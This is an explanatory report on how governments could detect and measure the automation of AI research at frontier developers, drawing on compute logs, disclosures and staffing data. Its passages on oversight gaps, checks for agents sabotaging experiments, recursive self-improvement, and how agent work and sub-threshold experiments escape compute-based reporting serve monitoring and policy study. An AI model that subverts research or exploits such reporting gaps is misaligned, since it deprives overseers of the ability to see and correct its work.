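# How governments could detect the automation of AI research: compute records, disclosures and staffing data

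## What automation of the training loop means and why governments want to see it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They develop each new model through a long series of smaller experiments. Researchers think of a change to the data or the training method, write code to test it, run the test and judge the result. They use what they learn in the next large training run, and then the cycle starts again. This cycle is the training loop, and for most of the field's history people did all of it. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 reports that AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas.

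Concern about automated AI research goes back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the modern form of this argument speculative. Governments have the narrower aim of finding out how much of the training loop AI does today and whether models are improving faster because of it, and they have to do so from outside the companies where it happens.

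### The loop, step by step

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides AI research work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide how much compute (computing power) each project gets. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, find bugs and build datasets. The two jobs overlap in practice, but AI has broadly progressed furthest in engineering. Most of the public detail comes from a single company, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and Anthropic has an interest in presenting its own product favourably.

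The loop begins with someone deciding what is worth trying. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Anthropic ran a test closer to daily work, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. This sample favored the models because Anthropic picked moments where the human had chosen badly. On 127 other moments where the human's move was already strong,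 the models won only about 20% of the time. According to AISI's summary for late 2026, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The next step is designing and coding the experiment, where the change is largest. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. AI also makes much of the material that experiments need. One employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he had used internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks for training future models), and that he could never have made so many alone. The best evidence on experiment design is a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers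 had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Running an experiment can be as simple as pressing a button, or it can involve spreading a job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues still found little data on how well AI does this. Anthropic has since described an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging flag causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This work would normally take two to three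 days. The incident is a single anecdote chosen by Anthropic, but it is consistent with an account from OpenAI. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct.

Once an experiment produces results, AI systems chart them and look for patterns across runs. They also grade the output of other models, which a person once had to do. Toner and colleagues call this method "LLM-as-a-judge" and report that developers use it at massive scale to filter training data and mark solutions. Anthropic says people are still better at judging which results to trust.

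The last step, launching the next large training run, is the one outsiders know least about. Chan and colleagues class it as a high-stakes decision, along with dividing compute between teams and releasing a model. An AI system might draft the memo for such a decision, supply the analysis or make a recommendation that managers adopt unchanged. Chan and colleagues propose asking staff about the AI system's role in each decision, perhaps as part of the sign-off for a training run.

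### From assistant to successor

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of this loop that people used to do. Chan and colleagues define it in nearly the same words. Toner and colleagues define it as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. That definition rules out automation without a speed-up, but whether automation speeds up progress is something a monitor needs to find out. It is more useful to reserve "acceleration" for a rise in the rate of AI progress compared with an earlier period, and then check whether automation has caused one.

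AI research can be automated to different degrees. Anthropic dates the lowest degree to 2023–2025, when staff asked a chatbot for snippets of code and pasted them into an editor. Next came coding agents that could write and edit whole files. The agents of 2026 run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, while a person supplies the goal. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading toward the next degree, where people would do little except set research directions and judge results. The highest degree is an AI system that designs and trains its own successor.

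Most writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean that far end, where AI systems improve their successors, which then improve theirs, with little or no human work in between. AISI reserves the term for full automation with no human intervention. Anthropic uses it for a system that can develop its successor fully autonomously, and says it has not built one. Salvaggio observes that people now also apply the term more loosely, to AI's growing ability to produce code without supervision. By that standard, several companies would already have achieved it. Toner and colleagues mention observers who see nothing fundamentally new in using AI tools for research and compare it to spreadsheets replacing paper.

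The degree of automation can also vary by task within a single developer. Agents might do nearly all the coding while people make nearly all the decisions about large runs. A single percentage for how automated the company is would hide that difference.

### Share, speed and control

A monitor might want to know how much of the work AI does, whether progress is faster as a result, or whether people still understand and control the process. A monitor can learn little about one of these from evidence about another. At a hypothetical developer, researchers always have to queue for chips. In the first year, its agents go from writing a third of the code to writing nearly all of it. The queue is just as long, so the company runs no more experiments than before and its models improve at the same pace. People still read every change to the code. In the second year, the company doubles its chips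 and runs the same experiments at a larger scale. Its models improve faster, but AI's share of the work stays the same and people review the code as before. In the third year, managers tell staff to approve the agents' changes without reading them. AI's share of the work and the pace of progress don't change, but the staff no longer know what is in their own code.

Anthropic reported a milder version of that first year in August 2026. Its risk report (a developer's written case about the dangers of its models) stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the merged code, according to Benzinga (2026), but the company did not believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and reviews developers' safety claims, explains that producing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, because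 coding is only part of the job. Developers can also underestimate acceleration. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it objected that the company's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before full automation. More compute can also speed up research, which is why Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes to AI less than half of the speed-up that METR later measured at the company.

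Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for example by checking AI output for errors. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could shrink this gap, because agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which no human workforce would accept. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work than people can check, and researchers who stop doing hands-on work lose the detailed knowledge they would need to notice mistakes.

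Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because staff cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. A developer in that position can accept slower progress or pass part of the reviewing to AI. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes, and it calculates that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The automated reviewer may well be an improvement on tired humans, but an outsider can no longer tell from a record showing "every change reviewed" whether a person looked.

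### The GovAI framework

The most complete attempt to turn these questions into measurements is the March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, from the research organisation GovAI. It keeps the extent of automation, the pace of progress and oversight apart, and proposes 14 metrics in four groups:

- Experimental metrics (five) come from tests on AI systems, such as how well a model performs research tasks or whether a company's checks would catch an agent that tried to sabotage an experiment.
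- Survey metrics (two) rest on what staff report about their use of AI and about its part in major decisions.
- Operational metrics (three) track research as it happens, including how researchers spend their hours and how often AI output turns out to be defective.
- Organisational metrics (four) draw on staffing, spending, the use of compute and the rules on what AI systems may do without approval.

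Tests measure what AI could do in the loop, and Chan and colleagues concede that the scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far off it is. The other groups of metrics cover what is happening inside a company, but nearly all of their data comes from the company itself. No single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, so Chan and colleagues recommend interpreting them together. For example, a rise in AI's role in major decisions would be more alarming if defects in AI output were also rising.

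Much of this was still a plan when the paper appeared. For instance, companies would first have to build systems that classify their compute by purpose, and agree on what counts as an attempt by an AI system to subvert research.

### Decisions that depend on the answer

Developers make some of the decisions. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose safety policies cover the risk of autonomous AI improvement. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a numerical threshold, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it when its models' capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote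 in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of the company, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The dispute is about measurement. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. A threshold of two is in the middle of that range. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

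Chan and colleagues identify several decisions for governments, including whether to require reporting, how much human involvement in AI research to require, and how to match regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation. A rule on human involvement would depend mainly on evidence about oversight, since approval from someone who cannot follow the work adds little. On pace, AISI warns that faster progress could bring forward capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological misuse, and could outpace efforts to measure them and build safeguards. Toner and colleagues also warn of strategic surprise, because research could accelerate enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems go into use.

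A coordinated slowdown would place the greatest demands on the data. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it also points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. There is also no agreed model of oversight for the data to support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like.

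Better data would not settle the whole debate about where automating AI research leads. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expect an explosion of capabilities and those who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so both groups may be able to reconcile the same new evidence with their views. Toner and colleagues still favour collecting it. People who disagree about where AI research is heading can agree that a safeguard that takes effect at a certain pace requires a good measurement of the current pace.

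### Who holds the records

The raw data lies with several kinds of organisation, and they see very different amounts of it.

| Holder | Records |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Logs of computing jobs, code histories, staff lists and pay, internal surveys, test scores of unreleased models, permissions given to AI agents |
| Cloud providers | Amount and type of computing rented to each customer, hours of use, bills |
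| Chip makers | Orders, sales and deliveries by customer |
| Investors | Accounts and spending plans; once a company lists its shares, public filings as well |
| Auditors and outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees, or the law obliges it, to show them |

Cloud providers and chip makers can help establish how much computing power a developer has, but a bill or a delivery note does not show whether an agent or a person set up the experiment, and investors see only totals. Outsiders can estimate a few quantities from public sources, and Chan and colleagues mention LinkedIn as a guide to headcount and hiring. Governments would still need the developer's own files to see how work within the loop is divided between people and agents.

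METR came unusually close to those files when its team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team had access to internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic kept the right to redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company used that right to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster.

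## How records can and cannot show that AI is speeding up AI research

Most of METR's evidence is redacted, so outsiders have little more than its headline estimate that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled. Cotra has worked backwards from that figure to estimate how productive the company's researchers must have become. Other writers start with how much faster AI makes a task such as coding, then estimate the effect on overall progress. The two calculations use much the same model but give very different answers.

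### Effective compute

Most estimates measure capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data ("software gains"). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures software gains by how much training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If this year's methods need a third as much compute as last year's, software has improved threefold. A developer that also trains with three times as much compute has raised its effective compute ninefold.

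Software gains come from research, which takes labour and compute for experiments. AI is modelled mainly as extra labour. Each record tends to cover only one part of this process: code counts and staff surveys relate to labour, cloud bills to compute, and benchmark scores to the resulting gains. To infer one part from another, an analyst has to assume how much each input contributes to those gains.

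### Working backwards from a doubling

Suppose software and compute used to contribute equally, each tripling effective compute every year, for a ninefold rise in total. Progress at twice that rate means two ninefold rises in a year, or 81-fold. If compute still only triples, software has to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three triplings instead of one. So software gains have to come three times as fast. If software had supplied two thirds of past growth, they would have to come 2.5 times as fast. (The general formula is 1 + 1/s, where s is software's share of past growth.)

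Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that software gains have ranged from threefold to tenfold a year. Those figures imply a software share of roughly 40% to 60%, and a required speed-up in software gains of about 2.7 to 3.5 times. Cotra uses 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

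To convert software gains into labour, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important and combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. With equal weights, the pace of software gains rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace therefore takes nine times as much labour, and multiplying it by 2.5 takes about six times as much. Cotra's wider range gives four to nine times as much labour.

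Even that would not be enough for long, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips grew quickly enough to offset this and keep progress steady. Hiring still grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore puts today's uplift at perhaps tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a similar uplift, of twelvefold. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That is much more than a tenfold increase in staff, since ten times as many people rarely get ten times as much done.

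Every step in this derivation depends on an assumption. The table starts from the case where software accounted for half of past growth and labour has to rise ninefold.

| Assumption | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|
| The benchmark index behind the doubling tracks effective compute | If training mostly improved the skills on the index, the real speed-up is smaller and so is the labour it requires |
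| Training compute grew at its old rate | If its growth rate also doubled, software gains only had to double and labour to rise fourfold; if its growth rate tripled, compute explains everything |
| Experiment compute grew at its old rate | With twice as much as the old trend would give, labour had to rise 4.5-fold |
| Labour and experiment compute have equal weight | If labour has a weight of one third, it had to rise 27-fold |
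| Labour can make up for scarce experiment compute | If it cannot, no increase in labour would have been enough |
| AI caused the rise in research productivity | Better staff or better management would account for part of the ninefold rise |

Labour may well have a weight of only one third, since *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two thirds. With that weight, labour would have to rise 27-fold to explain the speed-up alone. Such a rise is hard to believe, so anyone who accepts the weight has reason to suspect that extra compute caused part of the speed-up. A government could check whether compute grew more easily than it could check most of the other assumptions, because chips leave records such as orders and bills. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic's research compute, which credits AI with less than half of the speed-up, also differs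 from Cotra's on the role of compute.

### Working forwards from faster coding

A research task might take 16 hours, half of them spent coding. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the coding takes one hour and the whole task takes nine, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take eight hours, so the researcher could never work more than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

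In the model above, with equal weights throughout, 1.8 times the labour makes software gains come 1.3 times as fast and overall progress less than 1.2 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research put the true rise in labour productivity at about 1.6 times in spring 2026, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold rise. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reckons that the rise Greenblatt estimated would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

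Amdahl's law also gives a way to test Cotra's result. Researchers could work nine times as fast only if the tasks that AI does not speed up previously took no more than a ninth of their time. AI would have to save time on nearly everything they do, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. AISI found that people still set priorities and judge results, but AI could be helping them do both faster. Records of how researchers spend their hours should show whether AI is saving time this broadly.

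Kwa's argument starts from output instead of coding speed. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day. If every project needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, researchers who wrote code instantly could finish at most twice as many projects, so they could write at most twice as much code, not eight times as much. Either researchers have found ways to use extra code in place of other work, for instance by running more experiments and deliberating less over each, or much of the extra code is worth little.

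Kwa considers the case where the extra code is useful. If code and other work have equal weight and can partly replace each other, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate changes little if it is harder to replace one with the other. Researchers would then shift time from coding to other work, so they would have to code perhaps 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and would be about 2.7 times as productive. If code could replace other work perfectly, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding. That would double their coding hours, so they would be coding only four times as fast and would be four times as productive.

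The weak point of this calculation is the value of the code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines (the central estimate) for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by that figure leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the researcher's uplift to about 2.1. If half of the remaining code adds nothing and nobody would have written it by hand, the uplift falls to 1.5. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, excluding any help from AI with work other than coding. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

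The table compares the calculations, with software supplying half of past growth and labour having the same weight as experiment compute.

| Starting point | Labour productivity | Pace of software gains | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding is 8 times faster, and projects need a fixed mix of work | 1.8× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| Code output is 8 times higher (Kwa's basic model) | 2.8× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
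| Overall progress is 2 times faster (Cotra's method) | 9× | 3× | 2× |

Timing may explain part of the gap, since Kwa used code figures for the second quarter of 2026 and METR's investigation ran until October. The rest must come from AI's help with other research tasks, extra compute, or an error in the measured doubling, and a code count is not enough to tell which.

### Whether labour can make up for scarce compute

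More or better labour can reduce the compute needed for research. Researchers who choose experiments more carefully may need fewer of them, and a well-designed small test can replace a large one. But if researchers can only test an idea at close to full scale, adding more of them just lengthens the wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. This is roughly the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour changes when their relative price changes by 1%. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one, in which case a shortage of either holds back research. The study's 27 observations, each of one company in one year, covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

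The basic version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggested that compute and labour were strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using far more of it per employee. The other version counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Frontier models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of about zero, meaning that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

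The data are too thin to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their headcounts mixed researchers with other staff, and they pieced together many of the salaries from job advertisements and websites. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both later wrote with Cunningham, calls their findings inconclusive.

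Chan and colleagues cite Erdil and Barnett for the argument that compute is a bottleneck. If the inputs to research are complements, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* offers some historical support. In it, a University of Chicago team reviewed the literature, ran small tests, and found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

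A compute bottleneck can exist but not limit progress until research is much faster than it is now. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case of mild complementarity between compute and research labour, with an elasticity of about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula with equal weights caps the increase at twofold, so labour alone could not have produced the tripling in software gains that Cotra infers. If Anthropic's compute did grow at its old rate, the measured doubling is therefore evidence against a bottleneck that strong.

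The dispute also bears on whether an acceleration could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson assume AI research is already fully automated and estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above one, progress keeps accelerating. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their estimates as between one and four. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts such returns by about two-thirds, to below one.

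Cunningham and colleagues express this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines several dozen benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimate that progress sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They use engineers' reports of their own productivity gains to estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure is rising. A company's progress could therefore double even if the gains weren't strong enough to compound.

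### Leading and lagging indicators

Test scores can give early warning, because a model can do a task before a company reorganises its work around it. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as leading indicators for this reason, and most records from inside companies as trailing ones. Employment data are especially slow to change, because if AI took over research quickly, staff could lose their role in the work well before hiring or layoffs reflected it. Measures of progress also lag, since better research methods may not affect a benchmark index until the company has trained and tested another model.

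Even the leading indicators are weakest for the highest-level research tasks, where they matter most. Toner and colleagues sort research tasks into four ascending levels: engineering, conducting experiments, generating ideas, and strategy and leadership. Tests exist for the lower two levels, but the workshop participants knew of none for the upper two. Full automation requires AI to handle all four, and evidence about the highest level may appear only shortly beforehand. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from each level to the next, which is useful only if the higher levels are not much harder.

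When AI already does most research work, small increases in its share can allow large increases in research speed. Tadepalli estimates that each time AI becomes able to handle tasks twice as long, it automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do until then. Starting from 90% automated, the next two doublings would bring AI's share to 96% and then to about 98%, which would look like a flattening curve on a chart. But if the human part is a strict bottleneck and AI does its part almost instantly, the maximum speed of research would rise from 10 times that of people working alone to 25 times and then to about 60 times. Automating the last 2% or so would remove this limit altogether. The share of work still left to people is more informative than AI's share because the maximum speedup is inversely proportional to it.

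The actual pace may be far below the limit. In Tadepalli's model, automating more tasks adds no computing power, so a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more work. Research speeds up greatly only if AI also becomes more efficient, so that the same chips can do the work of more researchers. A company short of compute could automate all of its research tasks and speed up only a little. Companies may also never automate every task, if each advance creates new work for people.

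### Whether new data can settle the dispute

Even good data may not settle where automation leads. The July 2025 workshop found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected a plateau could see a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress could blame poor software tools and predict that AI would soon improve. When AI automated a larger share of research, those who expected rapid progress saw gains that would speed up further automation, while those who expected a plateau saw AI completing the easy tasks before stalling on the harder ones.

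Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could go. In an "explosion," AI takes over more of the work and each gain speeds up the next. In a "fizzle," automation also spreads, but returns on research fall so fast that capabilities level off. Under Amdahl's law, a few tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. In the "expanding pie," people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and remain central even if progress is very fast. Early on, the records would look much the same in all four cases. They would show agents writing more of the code, staff reporting that they work faster, and progress picking up somewhat.

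Better records could help distinguish some of these possibilities. If researchers' hours pile up in the same few tasks year after year, that would favour Amdahl's law, while a shift of hours into tasks nobody did before would favour the expanding pie. Telling an explosion from a fizzle is harder, but Tadepalli's simulations suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI is becoming more efficient at a fixed set of tasks, which can be measured. He drew values for six uncertain inputs 200,000 times and got an explosion, or self-sustaining acceleration, in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs come from noisy historical data. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about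 the outcome, more than the other five inputs combined.

This partly answers the workshop's pessimism, because people with opposing forecasts could agree in advance to measure the same rate. But Tadepalli's result holds only within his model, which leaves out bottlenecks in experiment compute. The rate could also change during what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts," in which AI rapidly improves one part of training until that part reaches a ceiling or another part holds it back. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Records from a growth spurt could look the same as records from the start of an explosion.

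Events since the workshop partly support it. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared to show six months of progress in two months on the company's own benchmark index. Todd considered four explanations and thought the most likely were a fluke or an unusually large rise in training compute, with faster research less likely. He also listed evidence that would change this assessment, including whether the next one or two major models were also above trend. METR's later estimate covers a full year of progress, which makes a fluke less plausible. Cotra calls METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. But extra compute remains a possible explanation, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

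Experiments would be harder to explain away than trends. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then measure each team's progress. This would directly test whether labour and compute can replace each other, but it is expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

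## Compute records

Frontier developers almost certainly hold the research compute figures that Whitfill and Wu had to guess. Compute is expensive and teams compete for it, so Chan and colleagues expect that companies already track it meticulously to control costs and plan their infrastructure. A large training run takes months of planning and needs dedicated hardware. Sorting the records by purpose is harder, because companies keep them for billing and scheduling and can do both without noting what the work was for.

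### What schedulers and usage logs contain

Many teams share a developer's clusters of chips, and a program called a job scheduler sets the order in which their jobs run. For each job, it typically stores the account that submitted it, the project, the number and type of chips, the start and end times, and whether the job finished or crashed. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran gives the job's compute in chip-hours. Separate usage logs cover requests to trained models. For each request, they typically store the account, the model, the time, and the number of tokens (fragments of text a little shorter than a word) that the model processed and generated.

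Chan and colleagues would divide total compute among seven uses. Pre-training builds a new model from a huge amount of text and other data, mid-training continues with smaller and better-chosen data, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Experiments test ideas, usually at a smaller scale, and evaluation measures what models can do. Internal inference runs models for the developer's own staff and agents, while external inference runs them for customers. One classifier could label the jobs on a cluster, and another the logs of internal agents and chats.

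The boundaries between these uses are blurry. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model makes many attempts at a problem before each update to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which means that much of the compute used for training goes to inference. Models also write synthetic data for training their successors, and a company might record this work as internal inference, post-training or pre-training. Chan and colleagues warn that if companies use different categories, their figures may not be comparable.

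At least one developer has begun to publish such figures. In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* with a snapshot of its own numbers. Compute allocation is one of the paper's three measurements.

### Internal and external inference

Agents that take over research work run on internal inference compute, so its use is the most direct sign of automation in the compute records. The absolute amount is a poor guide because every use of compute tends to grow at a growing company. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing it with external inference, which should rise with the customer base whether or not the company changes how it does research.

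The invented developer in this table doubles its fleet of chips in a year.

| Use | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and mid-training | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| Post-training | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Experiments | 28,000 | 60,000 |
| Evaluation | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Internal inference | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| External inference | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **200,000** |

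Internal inference has gone from a quarter of external inference to half. If the company had only doubled in size, internal inference would have used 20,000 chips and external inference 80,000, and the ratio would still be a quarter. A company with no more automation than before could still end up with the actual chip counts, although the obvious interpretation is that the research staff is the same size as before and its agents do three times as much work.

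Suppose the company tripled its research staff and each researcher uses AI as much as before. That alone explains the 30,000 chips for internal inference. Suppose also that customers want three times as much output. This would once have taken 120,000 chips, but engineers have halved the compute needed to serve the released models, so 60,000 are enough. The saving doesn't apply to the internal agents, which run on an unreleased model that nobody has optimised yet. Customers' use would also take 60,000 chips if there had been no saving and they wanted only 1.5 times as much output because some of them had left for a rival.

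| Explanation | Research staff | AI output per researcher | Output for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automation | Unchanged | 3× | 1.5× |
| Cheaper inference for customers | 3× | Unchanged | 3× |
| Weak customer demand | 3× | Unchanged | 1.5× |

A developer could distinguish these cases by reporting tokens and research headcount along with chip-hours. Tokens are an imperfect measure of work, though, because an agent that makes ten attempts and discards nine uses about ten times as many tokens as one that succeeds at once. Staff in sales or legal departments also use the company's models, so the developer would need to separate research use from other internal inference.

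More efficient inference can also hide automation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's recent findings, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of raw compute could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A developer that improved at this rate could increase the research its agents do by the same factor without using a larger share of its compute to run them.

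Internal inference might also remain a small share of compute even after AI research is heavily automated. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, describes a leading company at that stage. Running the AI researchers takes only 5–10% of its compute, compared with 35% for their experiments and 20% for generating synthetic training data. These proportions could easily be wrong, but the reasoning behind them is plausible, since researchers who work faster need more experiments, whether they are human or AI. A government that waited for internal inference to dominate the records might wait until long after agents had taken over the research. The share also depends on what counts as internal inference. If the company included generating synthetic data, the share would be 25–30%, or three to five times as high.

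### What a list of large training runs leaves out

Compute thresholds apply to the training of an individual model. A common threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, which California's law on frontier developers uses. A developer could use the same total compute on a thousand experiments of 10²³ FLOP each without any single experiment reaching the threshold.

These experiments are large by ordinary standards. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 30% of that rate, one experiment keeps 1,000 chips busy for almost four days. At $2 per chip-hour, each experiment costs about $185,000 and the whole series about $185 million. A company could learn a great deal from such a series, and hand all of it over to agents, without any of the experiments appearing on a list of large runs.

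The agents themselves are even easier to miss. Running a trained model takes about two FLOP (a multiplication and an addition) per token for each active parameter, meaning each weight the model uses for that token. Agents that produce 10 trillion tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters therefore use 10¹³ × 10¹¹ × 2, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 2% of the threshold, and a training threshold wouldn't cover it anyway, because it is inference.

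Producing ten trillion tokens in a year would take about 6,300 agents, each writing 50 tokens per second around the clock. If inference achieves a tenth of the chip's peak speed, roughly 630 H100s could run all of them. This calculation leaves out the text that agents read and the extra compute that long documents require, which could raise the total several times over. Even a tenfold increase would leave the total at a fifth of the threshold.

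Final training runs appear to account for a small share of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Those runs took 9.6% of the money at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a single video model, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million.

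These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation. Experiments crash, need debugging and often have to wait for other experiments to finish, so their chips sit idle more often than in a final run. Suppose final runs take 10% of the spending and use the chips at 30% of peak speed, while everything else uses them at 15%. Final runs would then account for about 18% of the FLOP, so a list that contained only final runs would still miss more than four fifths of the total.

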